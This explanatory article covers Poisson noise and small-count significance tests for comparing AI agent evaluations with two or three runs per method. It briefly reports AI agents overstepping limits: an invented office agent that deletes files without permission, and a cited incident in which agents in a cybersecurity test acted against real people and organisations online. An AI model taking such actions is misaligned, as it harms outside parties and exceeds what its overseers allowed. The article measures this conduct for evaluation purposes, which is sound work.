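# Poisson noise and run-to-run variance in agent evaluations with two or three runs per method

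## What is counted in a run, and why does the count vary by chance?

An agent evaluation tests an AI system that works on a task over many steps. The system usually consists of a large language model and a surrounding program, which carries out the model's requests, such as running a command or opening a file, and returns the results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe the process as a loop. At each step, the model receives a context with all the earlier messages and generates a response, which may contain reasoning, text and tool calls. The environment then returns a result, such as a command's output, which is added to the context for the next step.

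Evaluations of this kind are expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. They used 25.58 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or more than 200 million for each pass through the benchmark. They write that most researchers try each task exactly once. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, surveyed 171 results from nine papers on agent evolution, a technique in which a program rewrites an agent's prompts and notes and keeps the versions that score higher. None of the results came with an estimate of variance, and only 6 were averages over more than one run. Evaluators who do repeat a test often run it three times. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, cite one comparison that averages three attempts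 per task and a benchmark whose developers ask for at least three.

Readers of such work therefore often face a difference of one or two events, and have to decide whether it means anything.

### Runs, events and rates

A *run* is one complete execution of an agent on a task, or on a fixed set of tasks, from a fresh start. A *method* is one configuration under comparison: a model with its training, prompt, tools and surrounding program. The *base model* is the unmodified model that the methods start from and that evaluators compare them with. (Elsewhere the phrase can mean a model with pretraining only, the first stage of training on large amounts of text.)

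An *event* is a countable occurrence in a run, such as a rule violation, an incident or a solved task. *Exposure* is the amount of observed opportunity for events, measured in runs, steps, hours or tasks. The *rate*, written λ, is the expected number of events per unit of exposure.

A real case shows why exposure matters. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* puts the number of such actions at 19, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 2. Those two numbers mean little until one knows that Mythos 5 had 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35, which gives about 0.40 and 0.06 actions per run. The choice of event matters too. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions happened in a single run,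 so anyone who counts runs with at least one action gets 9 of 43 against 1 of 35. (The 19 actions also came in clusters, and clustered counts vary more than counts of independent events.)

The figure 0.40 is only an estimate of the rate, which is what the method would produce on average over an endless series of runs under the same conditions. We can't observe the rate directly, only the count from those 43 runs. A second set of 43 runs would almost certainly give a different count, if only because models usually pick their words partly at random.

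Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka write that "One run is a draw." They tested three agents on two models, giving each agent-model pairing the same machine-learning task 52 times with the data, prompt and budget fixed. Results varied more between repeated runs of the same pairing than between different pairings.

### Counts, passes and scores

Not every result is a count of events, and the statistics depend on which kind of result an evaluator has.

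A count can be 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the events are rare and independent, the mean of the count determines how much it varies by chance, as the derivation below shows. A pass-or-fail result has only two possible values. Bjarnason and colleagues used pass-or-fail results from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent solves a task if its code passes a set of automated tests. A run's score is the fraction of tasks solved. If the agent passes a task with probability p, the result on that task has variance p(1 − p).

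A continuous score can fall anywhere on a scale. In the experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the agents had to improve a program that predicts late flights, and the score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. No formula connects the average of such a score with its spread, so the only way to learn the spread is to measure it across repeated runs.

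One set of runs can give several kinds of result. Of the 312 runs in that experiment, 10 broke the task's data rules and so failed on a pass-or-fail measure of compliance. Those 10 also included the seven highest-scoring runs.

### An invented example

In this invented example, which is small enough to check by hand, a company uses a language model as an office agent, and the agent sometimes deletes files it has no permission to delete. Each such deletion is an incident. Engineers try two remedies, method A and method B, and give the base model and each method three runs of equal length.

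| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Method A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Method B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The observed rates are 2 incidents per run for the base model, 1.33 for method A and 0.33 for method B. Method B had 83% fewer incidents than the base model in these runs, since (6 − 1)/6 = 0.83, but this difference alone does not show that method B causes a reduction of that size.

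The 83% reduction accurately describes these six runs, but readers will take it as a claim about what to expect from method B in the next hundred runs. That claim rests on only seven incidents, six for the base model and one for method B. One more incident for method B would have made the reduction 67%, and one fewer for the base model as well would have made it 60%. A drop from 600 incidents to 100 is also an 83% reduction, but there one incident more or less would barely change the percentage. A report should therefore always give the counts with the percentage.

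If the engineers had recorded only whether a run contained any incident, the same table would not have shown a difference between the base model and method A. Each had at least one incident in all three of its runs.

### From many small chances to a Poisson distribution

To judge a gap between two counts, we need to know how much a count varies between runs of the same method. The standard model treats the count as the number of events that occur across many opportunities, each with a small chance of producing one.

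If an agent runs for 200 steps and has a 1% chance of causing an incident at each step, independent of the other steps, the expected number of incidents is 200 × 0.01 = 2. The probability of no incidents is 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134. The probability of exactly two is 19,900 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁹⁸ ≈ 0.272, because there are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 ways to choose the two steps.

Now let the run have n steps and an expected count of μ, so that each step carries a chance of μ/n. The probability of exactly k incidents is

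P(k) = [n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1) / k!] × (μ/n)^k × (1 − μ/n)^(n − k)

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (and 0! is 1). Cut the run into ever finer steps while μ stays the same. The product n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1), divided by n^k, approaches 1, because its k factors all become nearly equal to n. The last factor approaches e^(−μ), where e is the constant 2.718…. What remains is

P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

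This is the Poisson distribution, which Siméon Denis Poisson published in 1837. The expected count μ is the rate times the exposure. For μ = 2, the probability of no incidents is 0.135 and the probability of two is 0.271, so a run of 200 steps is already close to the limit.

The chances need not be equal across steps. An agent may run a higher risk while it cleans up a folder than while it reads a message, and the formula still holds approximately if the chances are small and independent, with μ as their sum. The error in any probability is at most the sum of the squared chances, which is 0.02 for the 200 steps. The total over three runs also follows a Poisson distribution, because three runs together are a longer series of small chances, and its mean is the sum of the three means.

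The Poisson formula assumes that events are independent and that each one is unlikely. If one wrongful deletion makes the next more likely, the formula understates the variation. It overstates the variation when the events are solved tasks and the agent solves half of them, because each event is then no longer unlikely.

The same construction gives the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation is its square root. A single step contributes either 0 or 1 incident, with variance p(1 − p), where p is now the chance of an incident at that step. Variances of independent quantities add up, so 200 steps with p = 0.01 have a variance of 200 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98, just under the mean of 2. As the steps get finer, 1 − p approaches 1 and the count approaches a Poisson count, whose variance equals its mean.

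The standard deviation is therefore √μ. An evaluator knows the observed count n but not the expected count μ. Porter (2025) notes in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* that √n is a fine estimate of the standard deviation. For a count of 4, the standard deviation is about 2. If the expected count is also 4, about 80% of counts fall in the range from 2 to 6.

This variation is Poisson noise. Its standard deviation grows with the expected count, but more slowly, so it is half the mean at 4 expected events and a tenth of the mean at 100. Small counts are therefore noisier relative to their mean, even when every event is counted correctly.

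### What chance alone does to two equal methods

If two methods have the same rate and each has an expected total of 2 events over three runs, how often will their observed totals differ?

The table lists the Poisson probability of each total k when μ = 2. The third column is the square of that probability, which is the probability that both methods have total k. The last column is the probability that one method has k events and the other has k + 1, with a factor of 2 because either method may have the higher total.

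| Events k | P(k) | Both show k | One shows k, the other k + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1353 | 0.0183 | 0.0733 |
| 1 | 0.2707 | 0.0733 | 0.1465 |
| 2 | 0.2707 | 0.0733 | 0.0977 |
| 3 | 0.1804 | 0.0326 | 0.0326 |
| 4 | 0.0902 | 0.0081 | 0.0065 |
| 5 | 0.0361 | 0.0013 | 0.0009 |
| 6 | 0.0120 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 7 or more | 0.0045 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Sum (before rounding) | 1 | 0.2070 | 0.3575 |

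The two methods tie with probability 0.207, so they differ by at least one event with probability 0.793. The gap is exactly one event with probability 0.358. Two methods with no difference between them therefore finish at least two events apart with probability 0.793 − 0.358 = 0.435, or about 44% of the time.

The variance of the difference between two independent counts is the sum of their variances. Here that is 2 + 2 = 4, so the difference has a standard deviation of 2, and a gap of two events is ordinary.

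The same noise looks much more impressive in percentages. In about 64% of these comparisons, one method has at most half as many events as the other, so its developers could truthfully report a reduction of 50% or more. The invented totals of 6 and 1 differ by more than a factor of two, but a test of two counts is needed to judge whether chance could plausibly explain the difference.

### p-values and 95% intervals

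Such a test usually ends in a *p-value*: the probability, if the methods did not differ, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Say the two equal methods above had finished with 3 events and 1. For someone who knew that both expected totals were 2, the p-value would be the 0.44 just computed, the chance of a gap of two or more. (In practice nobody knows the expected totals, and a usable test has to work without them.)

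A p-value depends on more than the assumption that the methods are equal. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress that it tests every assumption behind the calculation. For event counts, these include the assumptions that the events are independent and that nobody picked this comparison for publication because its p-value was small. A tiny p-value means that some part of this set of assumptions fits the data badly, but it doesn't show which part.

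A p-value is not the probability that the methods are equal. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) introduces the American Statistical Association's formal statement, which includes this point among its six principles. A large p-value is also not evidence that the methods are equal. A result of 3 against 1 is unremarkable for two equal methods, but it is also what we would expect if one method had three times the rate of the other.

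A *95% interval* is a range calculated by a procedure whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. For a Poisson count, Porter recommends Garwood's procedure. The lower limit is the expected count at which the probability of seeing the observed count or a higher one is 2.5%. The upper limit is the expected count at which the probability of seeing the observed count or a lower one is 2.5%. For method A's 4 incidents, the limits are 1.1 and 10.2, so the interval is wide and extends further above 4 than below it. Because counts are whole numbers, the procedure can't cover the true value exactly 95% of the time at every rate, but it does so at least 95% of the time.

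The 95% is how often the procedure would produce an interval containing the true expected count if it were repeated many times. Once the limits are 1.1 and 10.2, the true expected count either lies between them or does not. A 95% probability that it does would require a Bayesian interval, which also needs an assumption about how plausible each rate was beforehand. People with statistical training get this wrong too. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statisticians, and found such misreadings in every group. People made somewhat fewer errors with interval estimates than with p-values, but error rates were still high.

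## How far apart must two small counts be?

When two methods have equal exposure, their counts must differ by at least six events to reach the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05, and by at least seven if the lower count isn't zero. These figures come from an exact test that uses only the two counts and the two exposures, so the expected totals don't need to be known.

### From two counts to one split

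Suppose that the base model and method B have the same rate of incidents and three equally long runs each. The rate affects the total number of incidents, but each incident is equally likely to come from either one, so seven incidents divide between them like seven tosses of a fair coin.

The algebra takes three steps. Let the expected counts be μ₁ and μ₂. The counts are independent, so the probability of seeing a events for the first method and b for the second is the product of two Poisson probabilities:

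P(a and b) = [μ₁^a × e^(−μ₁) / a!] × [μ₂^b × e^(−μ₂) / b!]

The total n = a + b also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean μ₁ + μ₂:

P(n) = (μ₁ + μ₂)^n × e^(−(μ₁ + μ₂)) / n!

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the probability of the split once the total is known. The exponential terms cancel, and what remains is

P(a, given n) = [n! / (a! × b!)] × s^a × (1 − s)^b, where s = μ₁ / (μ₁ + μ₂)

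This is the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in n independent trials with success probability s. If both methods have the same rate λ and exposures t₁ and t₂, their expected counts are λt₁ and λt₂, so s = λt₁ / (λt₁ + λt₂) = t₁ / (t₁ + t₂). The unknown rate cancels, and s is the first method's share of the total exposure.

For example, if two methods each have an expected count of 2 events, the probability that they finish 2 against 2 is 0.0733, and the probability that they have 4 events in total is 0.195. Dividing the first by the second gives the chance of an even split given 4 events, 0.375, which is also the chance of two heads in four tosses of a fair coin. If each method had an expected count of 20, a total of 4 would be very unlikely, but the chance of an even split of those 4 would still be 0.375.

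The test treats the total as fixed and uses only the split between the two methods. Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker defend this in *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance* by citing the statistician Reid's remark that "there is no information on the ratio of rates from the total count". A high total suggests that incidents are common, but it doesn't show which method causes more of them.

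The p-value is twice the total probability of the observed split and every more lopsided split in the same direction. The doubling accounts for gaps in the other direction, which would have been just as surprising.

Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, credit this test to J. Przyborowski and H. Wilenski. Beebe (2023), in *A Complete Bibliography of Publications in Biometrika for the decade 1940–1949*, dates their article to March 1940. The article is about dodder, a weed whose seeds turn up in sacks of clover seed. In their example, a 100-gram sample drawn before shipping contains no dodder seeds, and the buyer's own 100-gram sample contains three. Chance could easily explain the difference, since three seeds all land in the same one of two equal samples with probability 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25. Neyman (1952) named both Przyborowski and Wilenski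 in the dedication of a book to friends and colleagues lost in the Second World War. Przyborowski took his own life when he could not escape the advancing German armies, and Wilenski went missing.

### The smallest gap that counts

For each lower count, the table gives the smallest higher count that brings the two-sided p-value below 0.05 at equal exposure. The last column shows how quickly the p-value rises back above 0.05.

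| Lower count | Smallest higher count | p | p with one event fewer in the higher count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.049 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.041 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 23 | 0.035 | 0.0501 |

With five events or fewer in total, no split reaches the threshold. Two events against none gives p = 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. A gap of one event always gives p = 1, because no split of an odd total is more even. Ten against eight gives p = 0.81.

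As the counts grow, the required gap widens but the required ratio shrinks, from 8 when the lower count is 1 to 2.3 when it is 10. With hundreds of events, a modest percentage difference is enough. *Testing Consistency of Two Histograms* (2008) includes a worked example with counts of 492 and 424, where the higher count is 16% above the lower and p is 0.027.

In the invented office agent example, the base model had 6 incidents and method B had 1. If method B had no effect, each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible sequences of seven incidents would be equally likely. Method B has no incidents in 1 of these sequences and exactly one in 7, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 8/128 = 0.125. This means that one in eight comparisons with seven incidents would be at least this lopsided even if method B did nothing.

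Method A's 4 incidents against the base model's 6 give p = 2 × 386/1,024 = 0.75, so chance alone would often produce a gap that large. Method A's 4 against method B's 1 give p = 0.375. None of the three comparisons shows a statistically significant difference, although method B's 83% reduction looked large.

The test uses only each method's total, so runs with 3, 1 and 2 incidents give the same p-value as runs with 6, 0 and 0. The second pattern, however, would suggest that incidents cluster and that the Poisson model doesn't hold. Pass-or-fail results, where a run can contribute at most one event, require a different test.

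### An interval for the ratio of the rates

The same binomial distribution also gives a 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates, which shows how large or small the effect could be, as the p-value of 0.125 does not. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson trace this procedure to Chapman (1952).

Method B had one of the seven incidents, and an interval for its share of incidents can be converted into an interval for the ratio of rates. The lower limit for the share, s, is the value at which method B would have one or more of seven incidents with probability 2.5%. Solving 1 − (1 − s)⁷ = 0.025 gives s = 0.0036. The upper limit, 0.579, is the value at which method B would have one or none with probability 2.5%. At equal exposure, the ratio of method B's rate to the other method's is s / (1 − s), so its limits are 0.0036/0.9964 ≈ 0.004 and 0.579/0.421 ≈ 1.4.

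Method B's rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.4% to about 137% of the base model's, so the data are compatible with method B preventing nearly all incidents or causing 37% more of them. For method A, the interval runs from 14% to 280%.

The interval is also useful when a result passes the threshold. Six events against none gives p = 0.031, but the interval for the ratio runs from 0 to 0.85, so the result is compatible with a reduction of only 15%.

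### When one method had more runs

Unequal exposure changes only the share s. Suppose that method B had its single incident in six runs, while the base model had its six in three. Method B now has two thirds of the exposure, so under equal rates two thirds of the incidents should fall to it. The probability that at most one of seven does so is

(1/3)⁷ + 7 × (2/3) × (1/3)⁶ = 15/2,187 ≈ 0.007

Doubling the one-sided probability gives p = 0.014. In the reverse case, where the base model had six incidents in six runs and method B had one in three runs, the same counts give p = 0.53. The interval for the ratio also changes, because its limits scale with the base model's exposure divided by method B's. It runs from 0.002 to 0.69 in the first case and from 0.007 to 2.7 in the second.

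Exposure can also be measured in time. Gamma-ray astronomers point a telescope at a possible source and then at an empty patch of sky nearby, and the two observing times determine s. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) applies the test to systems observed for different lengths of time and notes that it works the same way whatever the underlying failure rate. The paper also warns that two-sided tests can be defined in more than one way. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson double the smaller tail, as the calculations here do. Another convention adds the probabilities of all splits that are no more probable than the observed one. The two conventions agree when exposures are equal, but with method B's six runs the second gives a p-value of 0.007 instead of 0.014, so evaluators should state which one they used.

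### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

Many charts show a separate interval for each method, and readers may be tempted to compare them by eye. The table gives exact 95% intervals for the expected count, calculated with the Garwood procedure that Porter recommends. For counts from three runs, the last column divides the interval limits by three to give a rate per run.

| Events observed | 95% interval for the expected count | Per run, for three runs |
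|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 0 to 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 0.01 to 1.86 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 | 0.08 to 2.41 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 0.21 to 2.92 |
| 4 | 1.09 to 10.24 | 0.36 to 3.41 |
| 5 | 1.62 to 11.67 | 0.54 to 3.89 |
| 6 | 2.20 to 13.06 | 0.73 to 4.35 |

The intervals for 0 and 6 events overlap between 2.20 and 3.69, but the exact test gives p = 0.031, so two counts can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. The intervals don't separate until the higher count reaches 9, where p is 0.004.

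Requiring two 95% intervals not to overlap is too strict because it guards against both counts being far off at once, in opposite directions. If two estimates have independent, roughly normal errors with the same standard deviation σ, each interval extends 1.96σ to either side, so the intervals separate only when the estimates are 3.92σ apart. But variances add, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and a gap of 1.96 × √2 × σ = 2.77σ already gives p = 0.05. A gap of 3.92σ gives a p-value of about 0.006.

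The opposite mistake is to check whether one method's count lies inside the other's interval. Method B's 1 incident lies outside the base model's interval of 2.20 to 13.06, which suggests a clear difference, but the test gives p = 0.125. The check ignores the noise in method B's count by treating it as the exact expected value. An interval for the ratio avoids both errors because it accounts for the noise in both counts.

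### Why the exact test is conservative

A test with a threshold of 0.05 should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of comparisons between equal methods. The exact test meets this limit, but with small counts its false alarm rate is far below 5%.

Counts are whole numbers, so only a few p-values are possible. With seven events at equal exposure, a 7–0 split gives a p-value of 0.016, 6–1 gives 0.125, 5–2 gives 0.45 and 4–3 gives 1. Only a 7–0 split passes the threshold, and it occurs in 1.6% of such comparisons when the methods are equal. With five events or fewer, no split passes, so false alarms are impossible.

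If two equal methods each have an expected count of 2 events over their runs, the exact test has a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% averaged over all possible totals, a tenth of the nominal rate. This strictness also makes the test less likely to detect real differences. Cousins and colleagues recommend wider use of the exact test in physics but warn that the effect can be severe at very low counts.

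Statisticians disagree about whether to accept this conservatism. Some favor fixing the total because it carries no information about which rate is higher, and because fixing it keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% whatever rate the two methods share. Others object that a repeat of the experiment would produce a different total. A test that lets the total vary has many more possible outcomes, so its possible p-values lie closer together and its false positive rate can come nearer to 5%.

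### Mid-P and the E-test

The simplest correction is *mid-P*. It counts the observed split at half its probability and the more lopsided splits in full. For 6 against 1, that gives 2 × (1 + 3.5)/128 = 0.070 instead of 0.125.

At equal exposure, mid-P equals the exact p-value for a result with one more event on the higher side. For example, mid-P for 6 against 1 is the exact p-value for 7 against 1. Using mid-P therefore lowers every entry in the second column of the threshold table by one, to 5 against 0, 7 against 1, 9 against 2 and so on. When two equal methods each expect 2 events, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.5% to about 1.7%, still well under 5%. But mid-P does not guarantee a rate of at most 5%, and among comparisons with exactly eight events in total, it raises a false alarm in 7%.

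Krishnamoorthy and Thomson let the total vary. They call their method the *E-test* because it uses an estimated p-value. The test first computes a standardised difference, which at equal exposure is the gap between the counts divided by the square root of their sum. For 6 against 1, this is 5/√7 = 1.89. It then estimates the expected count that the methods would share if their rates were equal, here (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5. Finally, it adds up the probabilities of all pairs of Poisson counts with mean 3.5 whose standardised difference is at least 1.89 in either direction. These pairs include 4 against 0, at 2.00, but not 3 against 0, at 1.73. The sum, which is the estimated p-value, is 0.070.

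For the dodder seeds, Krishnamoorthy and Thomson report a p-value of 0.088 from the E-test, compared with 0.25 from the exact test. They also calculated false-alarm rates for one-sided tests with a threshold of 0.05. When the expected count was 2 on each side, the rate was 0.8% for the exact test and 4.9% for the E-test. They conclude that most practitioners would prefer the E-test. But in their calculations its false-alarm rate sometimes slightly exceeds the nominal level, and Liu and Hsueh point out that no theory guarantees that it will stay within that level. The test's weakness is that it treats the estimate of 3.5 as the true value. The calculation needs software, such as the *e_test* function in ptools, a package for the statistical language R. The function's documentation advises caution with counts above 100.

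| | 6 against 4 | 6 against 1 | 5 against 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Mid-P | 0.55 | 0.070 | 0.031 |
| E-test | 0.56 | 0.070 | 0.020 |

The choice of test does not affect the conclusion for methods A and B, but with counts of 5 and 0 it determines whether the difference is significant. The engineers should therefore choose the test before they see the counts. Otherwise they could pick whichever test gives the p-value they prefer, and the false-alarm rate would no longer be the one they state.

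### The probability that one rate is lower

Engineers usually want to know the probability that method B has a lower rate. This requires a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing how plausible each rate was before the runs.

A *gamma distribution* is a convenient prior for Poisson counts. It makes the plausibility of a rate λ proportional to λ^(α − 1) × e^(−βλ). The probability of seeing k events in n runs is proportional to λ^k × e^(−nλ). Multiplying the two gives λ^(α + k − 1) × e^(−(β + n)λ), which is another gamma distribution, with α + k in place of α and β + n in place of β. The prior therefore works much like earlier data with α events in β runs.

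With α = 1 and β approaching 0, the prior is flat, so every rate is equally plausible beforehand. After three runs each, the base model's distribution has α = 7 and method B's has α = 2, with β = 3 for both. *Bayesian index of superiority and the p-value of the conditional test* (Doi, 2016) gives a formula for the probability that one such rate is lower than the other. At equal exposure, the formula again reduces to coin tosses, and the probability that method B's rate is lower equals the chance of at most 6 heads in 8 tosses, which is 247/256, or 96.5%.

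That figure comes from the same seven incidents as p = 0.125, so it is not stronger evidence, although it sounds much stronger. The two-sided p-value counts gaps in both directions, so the one-sided value is half of it, 0.0625. Mid-P counts the observed split at only half its probability, which lowers this to 0.035. Subtracting that from 1 gives 0.965. With flat priors and equal exposure, the probability that the second method is better always equals 1 minus the one-sided mid-P. For two events against none, it is 87.5%, even though the exact p-value is 0.5. For one event against none, it is 75%.

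The answer also depends on the prior, as the table shows for method B.

| Prior | Probability that method B's rate is lower |
|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/λ (α and β near 0) | 98.4% |
| Jeffreys prior, proportional to 1/√λ (α = 0.5, β near 0) | 97.5% |
| Flat (α = 1, β near 0) | 96.5% |
| Centred on 2 incidents per run (α = 4, β = 2) | 91.0% |
| Even odds that the rates are equal, otherwise flat | 67% |

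Doi uses a prior proportional to 1/λ, which he calls non-informative, and finds that the Bayesian probability is then always higher than 1 minus the one-sided p-value. The difference is largest when the observed rates are close, and it shrinks as the data grow. For method B, the Bayesian probability is 98.4%, while 1 minus the p-value is 93.75%.

A flat prior contains strong assumptions about the two methods, though it may look neutral. Before any run, it implies a two-thirds probability that one rate is at least double the other, and an 18% probability that they differ by a factor of ten or more. It also gives zero probability to method B having no effect, which engineers who have seen many remedies fail would not accept.

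The last row of the table starts from a 50% chance of no effect. If the rates are equal, the probability that method B has exactly one of the seven incidents is 7/128, or 0.055. If they differ, and method B's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, each of the eight possible splits has probability 1/8, or 0.125. The observed split is therefore 0.125/0.055 ≈ 2.3 times as likely if the rates differ, which lowers the probability of no effect from 50% to 30%. A lower rate for method B accounts for 96.5% of the remaining 70%, or 67% overall.

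A prior can be based on earlier data rather than a guess. Doi describes one that gives earlier data a reduced weight, so ten old runs of the base model at half weight would count as five. When such runs exist, this is an advantage over the exact test, provided that the engineers choose the weight before they see the new counts and report it with the result.

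## What if each run only passes or fails?

Many evaluations record only whether the agent finished its task. The number of passes then can't exceed the number of runs, and the coin-toss test for event counts doesn't account for this limit. An agent that passes 90% of the time averages 9 passes in 10 runs, with a variance of 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.9, whereas a Poisson count with the same mean would have a variance of 9.

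### Fisher's exact test

The usual choice is *Fisher's exact test*. Suppose the engineers in the invented office agent example had recorded only whether each run was free of incidents.

| | Clean runs | Runs with incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 3 |
| Method B | 2 | 1 |

Two of the six runs were clean. If method B made no difference, each of the 15 possible pairs of runs was equally likely to be the clean pair. Both runs belong to method B in 3 of those pairs, so the probability that both clean runs came from B is 3/15 = 0.20, and doubling it gives p = 0.40. The incident counts from the same runs gave p = 0.125, so the engineers would have lost a good deal of evidence by recording only clean or not clean.

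In general, let the two methods have n₁ and n₂ runs and k passes between them, and write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. If both methods pass with the same probability θ, every particular arrangement of k passes has the same probability, θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n₁ + n₂ − k). The unknown θ therefore cancels, as the unknown rate did for counts, and only the number of arrangements matters. The probability that the first method has exactly a of the k passes is

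P(a) = C(n₁, a) × C(n₂, k − a) / C(n₁ + n₂, k)

As in the test for counts, the p-value is twice the probability of a split at least this lopsided in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.

### Three runs against three

With three runs per method, the best result a new method can get is to pass all three while the base model passes none. Three passes can be distributed among six runs in 20 ways, and only one of these gives all three to the new method, so the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is 2 × 1/20 = 0.10. The test therefore can't reach 0.05 with three pass-or-fail runs per method.

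| Runs per method | p for all passes against none | Closest results with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | None |
| 4 | 0.029 | 4 against 0 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 4 against 0, 5 against 1 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 5 against 0, 7 against 1, 8 against 2, 9 against 3, 10 against 5 |

Extra runs of the base model help even if the new method stays at three. Three passes of three against none of five gives p = 2/56 = 0.036. (Common statistical software adds up the equally or less probable splits instead of doubling, which gives 0.018 here.)

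With three runs per method, the smallest possible p-value depends on the test. Like the exact test for counts, Fisher's test treats the total number of passes as fixed, whereas Barnard's test lets it vary. If both methods pass with probability θ, the chance that one passes all three runs and the other none is 2 × θ³ × (1 − θ)³. This chance peaks at 2/64 when θ = 0.5, so Barnard's test gives p = 0.031. Engineers who decide beforehand to claim a difference only after a 3–0 result will therefore wrongly claim one in at most 3.1% of comparisons between equal methods.

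That guarantee is sound, and it makes Fisher's 0.10 look too strict, but it covers only three passes against none. With three passes against one, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.40 and Barnard's gives at least 0.22. Even a method that raises the pass rate from 0% to 80% would pass all three runs only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

### Ten attempts at The Last Ones

AISI faced a milder form of the problem with The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished any. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished 6 of 10.

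The older checkpoint passed 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one passed 6 of 10, so the pass rate doubled from 30% to 60%. Nine passes can fall among 20 attempts in 167,960 ways, and 31,060 of these give the newer checkpoint six or more. If the checkpoints are equally good, the probability of that is 31,060/167,960 = 0.185. Counting gaps in either direction doubles it to p = 0.37, so two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large in more than a third of such comparisons.

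| Comparison | Passes | p |
|---|---|---|
| Newer against earlier Mythos Preview | 6 of 10, 3 of 10 | 0.37 |
| Earlier Mythos Preview against Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 of 10, 0 of 10 | 0.21 |
| Earlier Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5, first result | 3 of 10, 2 of 10 | 1 |
| Newer Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5, later result | 6 of 10, 3 of 10 | 0.37 |

The 95% interval for the difference between the two checkpoints' pass rates is −12 to +60 percentage points, so the newer one could be slightly worse or far better. If every pass rate is equally plausible beforehand, there is a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint's is higher. That is decent evidence of some improvement, but its size remains very uncertain.

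AISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 2 of 10 in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, but at 3 of 10 in its May post, without explaining the change. AISI may have rerun the attempts, rescored them or tested another version of the model. The Decoder labels the model in AISI's later chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber", which suggests another version, though AISI's own text calls it GPT-5.5.

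How to use the numbers depends on which explanation is right. If AISI reran the test on the same model, the two sets can be pooled into 5 of 20, and a change of one pass is well within chance. If it rescored the old attempts, there are still only ten attempts, and the change reflects a decision about what counts as finishing. If it tested another version, the sets belong to two different methods and shouldn't be pooled. The counts don't support a ranking of GPT-5.5 against the earlier Mythos Preview in any of these cases.

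### What AISI concluded, and from what

In April, AISI called Mythos Preview a step up over earlier models, and its evidence included more than three finished attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The average number of steps includes progress in unfinished attempts, so it carries more information than a count of finished ones. Testing the gap between 22 and 16 would require the spread between attempts, but AISI's chart shows only the lowest and highest attempt for each model. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level tasks, with five runs per task on average.

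In May, AISI wrote that the newer checkpoint had outperformed the earlier one, and cited this as an example of how much a model can change without a new release. The doubling on The Last Ones is weak support for that claim. The newer checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had never finished. If the earlier one also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, the results from both networks can be combined in one test, where the newer checkpoint has 9 of the 12 passes. With the total passes for each network held fixed, equal checkpoints would produce a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, with probability 0.07. The combined evidence is stronger than the evidence from either network alone, but it still doesn't meet the usual 0.05 threshold.

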